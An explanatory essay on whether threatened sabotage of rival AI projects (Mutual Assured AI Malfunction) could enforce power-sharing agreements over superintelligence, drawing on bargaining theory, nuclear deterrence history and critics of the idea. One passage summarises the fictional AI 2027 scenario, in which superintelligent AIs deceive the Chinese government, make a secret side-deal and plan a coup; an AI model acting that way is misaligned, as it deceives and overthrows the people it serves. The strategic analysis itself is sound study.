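# Threatened sabotage of rival AI projects as a backstop for power-sharing agreements

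## Why a promise to share power over superintelligence is hard to believe

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that reached it well ahead of the others might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or coalition of rivals could resist its actions. A power-sharing agreement is one way to make that prospect tolerable. In such an agreement, the states or projects that lead in AI promise the others a lasting share in its control, its benefits or the decisions about its use. This promise is hard to believe because the leader makes it while it still needs to placate its rivals, but would have to keep it after that need is gone.

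Writers on AI strategy have therefore looked for a backstop, a sanction held in reserve that makes breaking an agreement unattractive when goodwill and monitoring fail. One candidate is the threat of sabotage, with rivals ready to disable any AI project they believe would give one state lasting power over all the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Whether the threat would work depends first on why the promise to share power is hard to believe.

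The United States is currently the most likely leader. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publicly argues for keeping the country ahead and credits US export controls on advanced chips with holding China back. It acknowledges, however, that Chinese laboratories have built models close in intelligence to American ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that a state's rivals have to fear. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, leaving its rivals at its mercy. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, estimates a more than 50% chance that a state that builds superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. That is a guess, but even a much lower figure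 could alarm a government. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that a state would race because it believes superintelligence brings decisive military advantage, and that this belief also implies that racing raises the risk of great-power war. The leader therefore has a selfish reason to offer its rivals something.

### What a leader might offer

The simplest offer is a fixed split. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example with the United States and China. Each country has 10 units of resources today and an even chance of winning. Without a deal, the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. Under the deal, each would get 5,000.

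Forethought assumes that both sides care about the order of magnitude of what they hold, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that assumption, the gamble with even odds is worth no more to either side than a guaranteed 100 units, a fiftieth of what the deal provides. Even with uneven odds, both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as each has at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning.

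A more elaborate offer is to share control as well as proceeds. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Intelsat was the international body that governments set up in the 1960s to own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) had already proposed it as an alternative to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and CERN.

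The draft treaty has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States receives 52 per cent of the equity and votes, and the other eight receive 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent is shared among countries "in good standing", which chiefly means countries that have stopped training frontier models of their own. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale to later members, which could include China. Countries in good standing that do not join also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a "fair share" of newly valuable resources, whose size the draft does not specify.

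The treaty also leaves the largest questions open, because it is only an interim arrangement. The definitive one is to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Other countries would therefore give up their own frontier projects now in return for a part in negotiations that might begin after the decisive technology existed.

Under Forethought's draft, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States could not release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) alone. But enforcing the agreement also counts as a major decision, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, so its partners could not outvote it if it broke the agreement. The plan includes two safeguards against an American takeover of the project once AGI arrives. It gives leaders of every founding member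 access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and it splits the encrypted weights among the founders so that six of the nine must agree to unlock them.

The third example is a fictional scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes rapid AI progress with two possible endings, one of which includes a treaty between the United States and China. In December 2027 the two governments consider a pause, a merged project and an international regulator, but decide to do nothing because neither trusts the available technology to prove the other's honesty. They reach a deal in July 2028, negotiated by their superintelligent AIs.

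Both countries agree to replace their AI chips with hardware that can run only a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce the treaty. They replace the chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Once most chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war at home.

The public treaty gives each country nearly everything it wants. However, the Chinese AI serves its own ends and has used the treaty as cover for a second bargain, in which the American AI takes most of the resources of space, the Chinese AI takes the rest, and the Chinese government gets nothing. The American government knows about this bargain, but the Chinese government does not. By 2030, a coup that the AIs had planned for years has removed the Chinese leadership, and a world government under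 obvious American control follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that this is a forecast, not a recommendation. Their story has the most thorough enforcement mechanism of the three proposals, but the weaker government still loses everything because it cannot check what it has signed.

### Why a bargain that both sides want can fail

Political scientists described the underlying difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, given that war is costly and so some settlement should always exist that both sides prefer. Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them c_A and c_B respectively. Both states would then do better under any division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B than they would by fighting.

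Part of Fearon's answer is the commitment problem: a party whose power will grow cannot bind itself today to keep a promise that it will later gain by breaking. To show how this works, Fearon lets the two states bargain again in every period and lets A's chance of winning rise from p₁ in the first period to p₂ in the second, where it stays. From the second period on A will demand as much as its new strength allows, and B will give in, because by then fighting would be worse. B knows this at the start. The best A can do in advance is to hand B the whole prize for the first period, and sometimes that is too little. In the model B attacks at once whenever

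δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the states care about the future. In words, B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power relative to what a war would cost it.

In this model, neither state is greedy, and both know the odds and understand each other's motives perfectly. Fearon writes that B fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown stronger, not because it expects an invasion. The incentive to renege comes from the situation, so better diplomacy or a more trustworthy leader in A would not remove the problem.

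Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914. German and Austrian leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. In Fearon's account, the fear of Russian growth made Berlin more willing to risk war, but it led to war only in combination with other causes.

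Parties that expect to deal with each other again often keep their promises, because cheating would lose them the gains from future cooperation. Fearon illustrates where this fails with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than shoot it out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't restrain them, because whoever gets shot can't retaliate. A leading state with a decisive strategic advantage is in much the same position.

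Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism causes several kinds of bargaining failure, from preventive war to fights over strategic territory. A state that is weak now but expects to be strong later must offer its opponent enough to prevent a fight in the meantime. The most it can credibly promise is everything there is to divide, minus what it will be able to take by force once it is strong. Its opponent will fight now if it can secure more than that by fighting.

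Powell also has war destroy a fixed fraction d of all future benefits. If both states care enough about the future, bargaining breaks down when

Δ(1 − d) > d

with Δ standing for the rise in the growing state's chance of victory. Small or gradual shifts leave room for a deal. Large and rapid ones do not, and superintelligence, if it does what its builders hope, would be about as large and rapid a shift as one can imagine.

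### A promised half, in numbers

Suppose a leader and a rival are evenly matched this year and have ten years of output to divide, at 100 units a year, or 1,000 in total. If they fight now, the war destroys a fifth of everything and the winner keeps the remaining 800 for good, so at even odds each can expect 400 from fighting. A half share without war is worth 500, so both prefer it, and the leader sincerely offers it.

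At the start of the second year, the leader's project delivers superintelligence. There are 900 units left, and the leader owes the rival 450 of them. If the leader can now refuse to hand them over without consequence, it keeps all 900. The rival can foresee this in the first year, so the promise is worthless to it. The leader can hand over only the first year's output before the shift in power, which limits its most generous believable offer to 100 units. The rival fights because an immediate war would give it 400. This is also worse for the leader, which now expects 400 units instead of the 500 it would have received from the bargain. The leader would have gained from being able to bind itself to its promise.

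Refusal might not be free. Suppose that a refusal in the second year still means a war, that this war again destroys a fifth of what is left, and that only the odds have moved. The leader should then be willing to concede something to avoid the fight. How much depends on how far its chances have risen:

| Leader's chance of winning from year two | Most the rival can count on over ten years | Rival's better course in year one |
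|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shift) | 640 | Accept a deal |
| 75% | 460 | Accept a deal |
| 83% | 400 | Either |
| 100% | 280 | Fight |
| 100%, and refusal is free | 100 | Fight |

A bargain still holds if the rise is no more than 33 percentage points. If a fifth is destroyed, Powell's condition for very patient states gives a tighter limit of 25 points, because one year's output handed over in advance matters little over a long horizon.

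The fixed split between the United States and China also has a timing problem. Forethought shows that the gains from such a deal are greatest when the odds of winning are even and shrink as one side pulls ahead, so the best time to sign is before anyone knows who will win. But the winner has to share power only after it has won, when it has the least reason to honour the deal.

### What a backstop has to do

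Courts can enforce private contracts when one party is tempted to break them, but no court can make great powers keep their agreements. Forethought observes that reputational damage and sanctions mean little to a state that can win a decisive advantage by reneging. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists mechanisms for credible non-aggression and benefit sharing among its open questions. Without an outside enforcer, the parties can rely only on what they can do to one another, which is described in terms from nuclear strategy.

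Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail. A missile shield that would stop most incoming warheads gives an enemy little reason to launch them. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act feasible but threatens retaliation, such as destroying the attacker's cities. The threat depends on having forces that can survive the enemy's first attack. Retaliating with those forces is called a second strike, and missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard means of delivering one. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the situation in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, as the United States and the Soviet Union could for much of the Cold War.

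A preventive attack, by contrast, aims to stop a rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a weapon.

Nuclear weapons may not be enough to hold the winner of an AI race to a promise to share power. The loser could threaten a second strike if the winner broke its word, but Hendrycks and colleagues say superintelligence could take away that ability by making the oceans transparent enough to find submarines, locating mobile launchers, or building effective missile defences.

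Fearon's model hints at a remedy. The declining state also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to fight later, when the leader makes new demands. If it could, its bargaining power would not fall, and it would have no reason to attack now. A backstop is meant to supply that missing commitment.

The rivals have to be able to detect a breach. The nuclear arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites and on-site inspections for this. Satellites can also give a fair estimate of a data centre's capacity, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that it is much harder to tell from outside what algorithms are running there or what the resulting AI can do, particularly once developers keep their best models to themselves. The leader also has to see that its rivals can still carry out the threatened sabotage, or it may risk breaking the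 agreement.

The sanction must also remain effective after the shift in power that tempts a party to break its promise. One approach is for the parties to stay vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted missile defences so that each superpower stayed exposed to the other's retaliation, and Forethought suggests that AI powers might likewise agree to keep a way of disabling each other's capabilities. Another approach is to make the shift smaller. Fearon points out that a rising state can benefit from giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this may spare it an attack. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, reach a related result for technology races. When a leader shares discoveries with a laggard, the laggard can start racing again if the leader reneges, so the deal can hold where a promise of payment alone would not. This works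 only when the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

Finally, the leader must stand to lose more than it gains by breaking the promise. In the ten-year example, the leader gains 450 units by refusing to share, on top of the 450 it would have kept anyway. Suppose that refusal brings an attack which, if it succeeds, destroys everything the leader has. A leader that values every unit equally will still refuse unless the attack has at least an even chance of success. Under Forethought's assumption about how states value resources, a much smaller chance is enough. For a leader that thinks in orders of magnitude, going from 5,000 units to 10,000 is a modest improvement and falling to 1 is a disaster, so it will keep the deal if refusal carries about an 8 per cent chance of disaster. Rivals designing a backstop would have to guess, before the shift in power, which of these two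 leaders they will face.

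## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the sabotage threat as proposed

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, argues that states already have a backstop against broken promises. It holds that large AI projects are so easy to disrupt, and so threatening to states that do not own them, that rivals will sabotage any bid for dominance even without a treaty that requires it. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI.

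Deterrence is one part of a wider plan. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and making more chips and drones in the United States to keep the country competitive. It favors this plan over leaving developers alone, a worldwide moratorium, or a government-run race for a monopoly on superintelligence, which it predicts rivals would notice and resist.

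### From fear to deterrence

The argument starts from the danger to rivals if one state alone builds superintelligence. That state might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, in which case the AI could endanger every country, including the one that built it. A rival doesn't need to know which will happen, because its survival is at risk either way.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the leader's main military advantage would be the speed at which it could invent and field new weapons, more than any particular weapon. They add that Russia would not be reassured if the United States said superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. This is the commitment problem Fearon described, and it gives rivals a motive for sabotage.

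The fear of domination and the fear of lost control call for different remedies. Domination depends on the gap between states' AI capabilities. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's. An AI that escapes control is dangerous however small the gap, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the leading state's allies to worry about it. Even if everyone believed a power-sharing agreement, it would therefore remove only part of the motive for sabotage, because a rival with a guaranteed half share would still have reason to stop a reckless project.

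Critics doubt that superintelligence would bring domination. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, that it could probably steal American models, and that it could protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate after a first strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Discoveries would still have to be tested and factories built, so no state would gain control over the rest in a single moment.

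Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which AIs design their successors without human help, could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. Most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and no government can base its security on the hope that they are wrong. The companies' plans don't prove that a recursion would work, but the argument for sabotage depends only on governments fearing one. Mazarr accepts that perceptions matter as much as reality in such a contest, but writing in 2026, he saw little sign that Washington or Beijing expected a sudden strategic defeat.

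Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals can disable a project they fear, because frontier AI depends on physical infrastructure that is hard to protect. It needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

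The authors conclude that states will act because they have the motive and the means. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rival technology and preparing to disrupt it, so preparations can begin without a bold decision by any leader. Wildeford and Delaney reply that governments today regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that to change, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

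Finally, a state that foresees sabotage should decide not to make the bid. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that this last step requires every major power to be confident that at least one other takes superintelligence seriously, that this other power will escalate to stop a bid, and that the escalation will either succeed or end in total war. If the threat is real but the leader does not believe it, the leader would race and the rival would attack, leaving both sides worse off.

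### Whether MAIM is already the default

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime. They argue that states can enter it without lengthy negotiations, just by understanding the situation they are in. They were more cautious in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that introduced the paper to a general audience that same week. In it, they expected MAIM to become the default as nations recognised the possibility of sabotage. By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were describing the default as "unstructured preemption", which they said the right measures could convert into stable deterrence.

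These claims differ because sabotage can be the default without deterrence, for example if states attack each other's data centres whenever they are alarmed. The September version is the easiest to defend, because it requires only that states have the motive and the means for sabotage. It is also the least reassuring, because governments would still have to build a stable standoff.

Wildeford and Delaney complained early on that they could not tell whether the paper was predicting MAIM or recommending it. In the comments under their essay, a defender of the paper conceded that it could have been clearer and suggested how to separate the two. As a description, MAIM refers to the fortunate fact that states can watch and cripple any rival project that needs vast, centralised computing power, and have an incentive to do so when they fear that they will fall far behind or that the project will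 escape control. As a recommendation, MAIM means that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability even as circumstances change, for instance if AI comes to need less centralised computing or if governments start to harden and conceal their projects. Delaney later concluded that the original paper had defended both.

The prediction and the recommendation could each be right without the other. If states are not going to threaten sabotage by themselves, someone who thinks the threat useful has more reason to promote it. Even if states do threaten sabotage, going along with the standoff could be the wrong policy. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might refuse, by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, hardening them, and hiding their progress. They consider this risky, though not obviously riskier than a MAIM standoff without clear rules.

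Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to hold in the case where America leads and China threatens. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. He treats the steps as largely independent, although he notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The estimate is one analyst's judgement, but at 25 per cent the predicted outcome would be far from the default.

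Whether to recommend MAIM depends on how one weighs three futures that Delaney compares: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown followed by a future that America and China share, and an unopposed American race followed by a future that America dominates. No forecast can settle that comparison. Someone who thinks researchers have almost no hope of making superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept a high risk of war to get one. A person who expects researchers to succeed without a pause, and who fears nuclear winter more, will want to avoid provoking anybody.

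### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, which runs from acts that states already tolerate to acts of war.

Espionage is the lowest rung of the escalation ladder. A rival's intelligence services find out what a project is doing and how close it is to something dangerous. This does no damage, and the rival can then judge whether it needs to escalate further. A commenter defending the paper suggests that stealing a model could count as a mild form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

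Covert sabotage is the next step up from espionage. The rival degrades the project, and the developers may not know whether they were attacked or made a mistake. A leader that cannot identify the attacker has nobody to retaliate against, which lowers the risk of war. However, if the attack looks like an accident, the leader does not learn from it that it has crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace the source. That seems right for a state deciding whether to start an expensive project, but it is less clear how a state would learn from an anonymous attack what it must stop doing.

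An overt cyberattack gives up concealment to send a clear message and perhaps do greater damage. The next step is a physical attack on data centres or the infrastructure that serves them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper that favours deterrence over racing, observes that Hendrycks and colleagues carefully present this as a last resort for stopping a project. The highest level of escalation is broader hostilities, in which the rival threatens things unrelated to AI.

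*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that this highest rung changes the kind of deterrence from denial, by attacking the project itself, to punishment, by threatening other assets. MIRI expects attacks on AI projects to cause only delay, and it doubts that the prospect of delay would deter a state hoping for world dominance. If MIRI is right, deterrence depends mostly on the threat to other assets, which is the most dangerous rung.

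Unlike a single all-or-nothing threat, the ladder gives the leader several chances to back down and lets the rival test whether a mild measure is enough before trying a severe one. Delaney adds that small attacks can show the leader where the rival's limits lie and leave time to negotiate before a war. Hendrycks and Khoja think the ladder would be useful even against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend resources protecting its project. If it hardened the project and refused all demands for transparency, they say, its rivals would have ample confirmation that its intentions were belligerent.

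Hardening data centres does not prove hostility, because a state that feared an unjustified attack would also want to protect them. Mazarr recommends that the United States do so for defensive reasons. Rivals could treat hardening as proof of hostility only if everyone had first accepted that a peaceful state leaves its projects exposed.

### Keeping the projects vulnerable

Several of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues propose for maintaining the standoff are meant to bring about that acceptance. States would first discuss the escalation ladder, which they could do through official talks or unofficial meetings between experts, so that each understands which acts would provoke which responses and does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a general war.

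States would also build their data centres far from cities. An attack would then kill fewer people, and the victim's government would come under less pressure to retaliate. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure. This is meant to make rivals more willing to attack, and so make their threats more credible, since a threat to kill thousands of civilians is hard to believe. Mowshowitz notes that some states have instead placed military targets among civilians to discourage attack.

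The least intuitive measure is to avoid hardening AI projects. Barnett and Scher say security must be good enough to keep models away from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival states to observe the projects and interfere. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose level 5 cybersecurity, the highest grade, which aims to withstand the most capable state attackers.

*Against racing to AGI* gives the reason for accepting such exposure. If projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals would still have missiles, and the arrangement would depend on the threat to use them. Weak cyber defences therefore offer some protection against physical attack. But they also allow a rival to steal the model, which a leader may consider a serious drawback.

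Rivals might be able to impose some of this vulnerability without the leader's consent. The defender in the comments suggests that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data centre while its rival was still building it. Both sides would have to agree to other measures, such as keeping computing power in a few known places even when it no longer has to be there.

States also need to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, or they may attack a data centre that is only running a consumer chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues propose greater transparency and, in time, AI-assisted inspection. An AI system could examine a data centre's activity and report whether it broke the rules, without passing trade secrets to a foreign inspector. Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that these tools do not yet exist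 and may not arrive until AI has passed the critical thresholds.

MIRI argues that the plan for getting transparency is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states can demand inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival's project. But a state that needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed a line has no clear point at which to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual path, in which states start with their own spying and add verification later. This avoids the circularity if spying alone reveals enough to make the early threats believable.

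The furthest-reaching measure is a joint off-switch, which would let more than one state halt a project. It would replace an outside attack with a shutdown the parties had agreed on beforehand, much like the kill switches in Forethought's draft treaty. A later proposal, *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, extends the idea by letting every participating nation, as well as an international body in charge of computing resources, stop a project. A switch avoids the need for missiles or hackers, but the state that hosts the data centre is best placed to disconnect the switch.

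### Preemption instead of retaliation

Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as similar to MAD because, in both, no power dares to grab a monopoly for fear of a crippling response. The difference is when the response comes. Under MAD, retaliation follows an attack, so a state can own thousands of warheads without provoking anyone as long as it does not launch them. Under MAIM, a state provokes an attack by building a capability its rivals fear, and they act before it has that capability.

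Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching device and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They call both "preemption", although strategists usually reserve that word for striking an enemy that is about to attack and would call these attacks "preventive".

This difference answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney list conditions that made MAD work and that MAIM lacks, including a reliable ability to retaliate and certainty about who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM needs neither, because a state sabotages a project when it sees an imminent threat rather than after an attack. They also argue that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions often held imperfectly in practice. Other objections remain, because a state that acts before an attack has to judge what its rival will soon be able to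 do, which is harder than detecting a missile launch.

Mazarr draws a much more damaging conclusion, that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". In his account, secure second-strike forces kept the nuclear peace. Both superpowers experimented with weapons and doctrines for a first strike, but their leaders always recognised that a large nuclear attack would be futile. MAIM instead makes the first strike the normal means of enforcement. A year earlier, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had made related criticisms in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), which warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

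His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse, conceal and defend its own projects, so that an attacker could not expect to escape the consequences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also from RAND, likewise take resilience as the lesson of the Cold War.

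The two camps thus give opposite advice about data centres while appealing to the same history. That history can support either because MAD protected missiles but left cities exposed, and an AI project resembles both. It is like a city in that its owner values it and a rival can hold it hostage, but it is also like a missile force because it may produce the means of attack or defence. Leaving the project exposed is stabilising if the main danger is that it will suddenly yield a decisive weapon. If AI develops as gradually as Mazarr expects, exposure mostly gives a nervous rival a target.

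### Earlier threats to strike first

Proposals to stop a dangerous technology by force date from the start of the nuclear age. During the American nuclear monopoly, from 1945 to 1949, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. In a speech in August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the US Navy secretary Francis Matthews suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech. The United States drew up plans against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not carry them out either.

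This record gives MAIM some support, since governments and serious thinkers considered preventive action when they feared a rival's new weapon. It also gives reason for doubt, because those governments let both the Soviet Union and China develop nuclear weapons. Mowshowitz adds the example of North Korea, which gambled correctly that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it. The attacks on Iran's programme show that states will sometimes act, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

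The closest forerunner of MAIM in the AI debate appeared two years earlier. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Countries would track every specialised AI chip sold and lower the limit on computing power as training methods improved. Yudkowsky argued that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, the countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, and should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war.

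Yudkowsky's reason was that nobody could control superintelligence, so everyone would die whoever built it. He wanted diplomats to avoid presenting the matter as a contest between nations, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as one, with loss of control as an additional danger. In Yudkowsky's scheme, states first agree on a rule and then use force to uphold it, whereas under MAIM they threaten force first and may reach agreements later. A backstop for a power-sharing deal would look more like Yudkowsky's scheme in this respect, because states would already have an agreement that the leader could break.

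### How the authors expect the standoff to end

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the world to build superintelligence eventually, whereas Yudkowsky set no date for ending his moratorium. The standoff is meant to allow time for research on controlling AI and for developing better ways to check what rivals are doing. Once the great powers judged the risk acceptable, they would begin an intelligence recursion slowly and under joint supervision, and would negotiate how to share its benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore need MAIM to hold for only "some years", less time than MAD has lasted, until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify more reliably.

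In this ending, the leader cannot finish the project alone because a rival can still stop it by sabotage, so the leader bargains and the rival gets a share. The slow pace also helps, as Powell's model would suggest. But the rival's bargaining power lasts only as long as its ability to interfere. Mazarr warns that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack altogether. Joint supervision would have to keep that from happening while the supervised AI became more capable.

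Delaney sees a similar weakness in the waiting period. If states hold back for years or decades, each will have a growing motive to build superintelligence in secret and will suspect the others of doing so. He thinks the outcome depends crucially on verification, because a state that cannot confirm that its rivals are complying will feel pressure to defect first.

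## Recognising a bid for dominance

A state that intends to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance has to recognise the bid in time. It needs a red line, an announced or understood trigger for the threatened sabotage, and a way to detect when another state has crossed it. Both are harder to establish for AI than for a missile launch, because several large companies build better AI as part of their ordinary business.

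### Intelligence recursion as the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an intelligence recursion as the threshold, which their paper defines as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D" (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). In a social media post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks described thousands of AIs doing all the work of AI research, probably for months, and said that outsiders could notice this and disrupt it.

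The fear is that a recursion would make a short lead permanent. If research went ten times as fast, a six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at the old pace. A defender of the paper, commenting under the essay by Wildeford and Delaney, says this is why a recursion counts as a bid for dominance when other AI development might not. Humans would also supervise the work least closely during a recursion, so a state that mainly fears a runaway AI has reason to draw the line there too.

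David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, says a state must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing the red line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain clearly where it lies. Recursion meets the first condition fairly well if, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it is the most plausible path to dominance. The critics focus on monitoring and clarity.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing" problem. If the United States approaches superintelligence in small steps, no single step looks worth a war, and China cannot say in advance which step would go too far. Abecassis expects the same problem with recursive self-improvement, because AI's help to AI researchers should grow smoothly from one model to the next.

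Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late. A recursion might run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take "too fast" to mean days to weeks. Even a slower recursion would leave little margin, since a laboratory could move quickly from something everyone permits, such as AIs that write software unaided, to a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

Moving the line back to the building of models that could carry out a recursion creates other difficulties. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so the line would cover ordinary products. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make it much more capable after training by giving it better tools. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.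 Rivals could monitor those, but the world would have to wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. If a recursion still proved too late a line, states could use the same inspections to enforce earlier ones. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Courts likewise enforce laws that depend on inexact words such as "reasonable". But Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to sabotage "AGI" would be too vague to guide anybody.

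Karl Mueller gives another argument for vagueness in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If the line is explicit, an opponent knows how close it can safely come, whereas a less precise threat might have kept it further away.

The comparison with cyberattacks is limited because a recursion is harder to recognise. When an attacker blacks out a city, both sides know what has happened, and only the response is uncertain. With a recursion, it is uncertain whether one is happening at all. A peaceful state can also avoid anything resembling an attack on a power grid without giving anything up, but to stay well clear of a recursion it would have to give up tools that AI laboratories now use every day.

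The objections about gradual progress and about speed partly exclude each other. Gradual progress gives rivals years to watch but no obvious moment to act, while a sudden recursion would make the moment obvious but leave little time. The worst case for a rival is progress that starts slowly and finishes fast, which evidence from late 2026 makes easy to imagine.

### How much AI research AIs already do

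Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. Its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and its AI agents delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic adds that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people, so the company has not reached the threshold that Hendrycks and colleagues define.

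METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 to measure AI's effect on the company's progress. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

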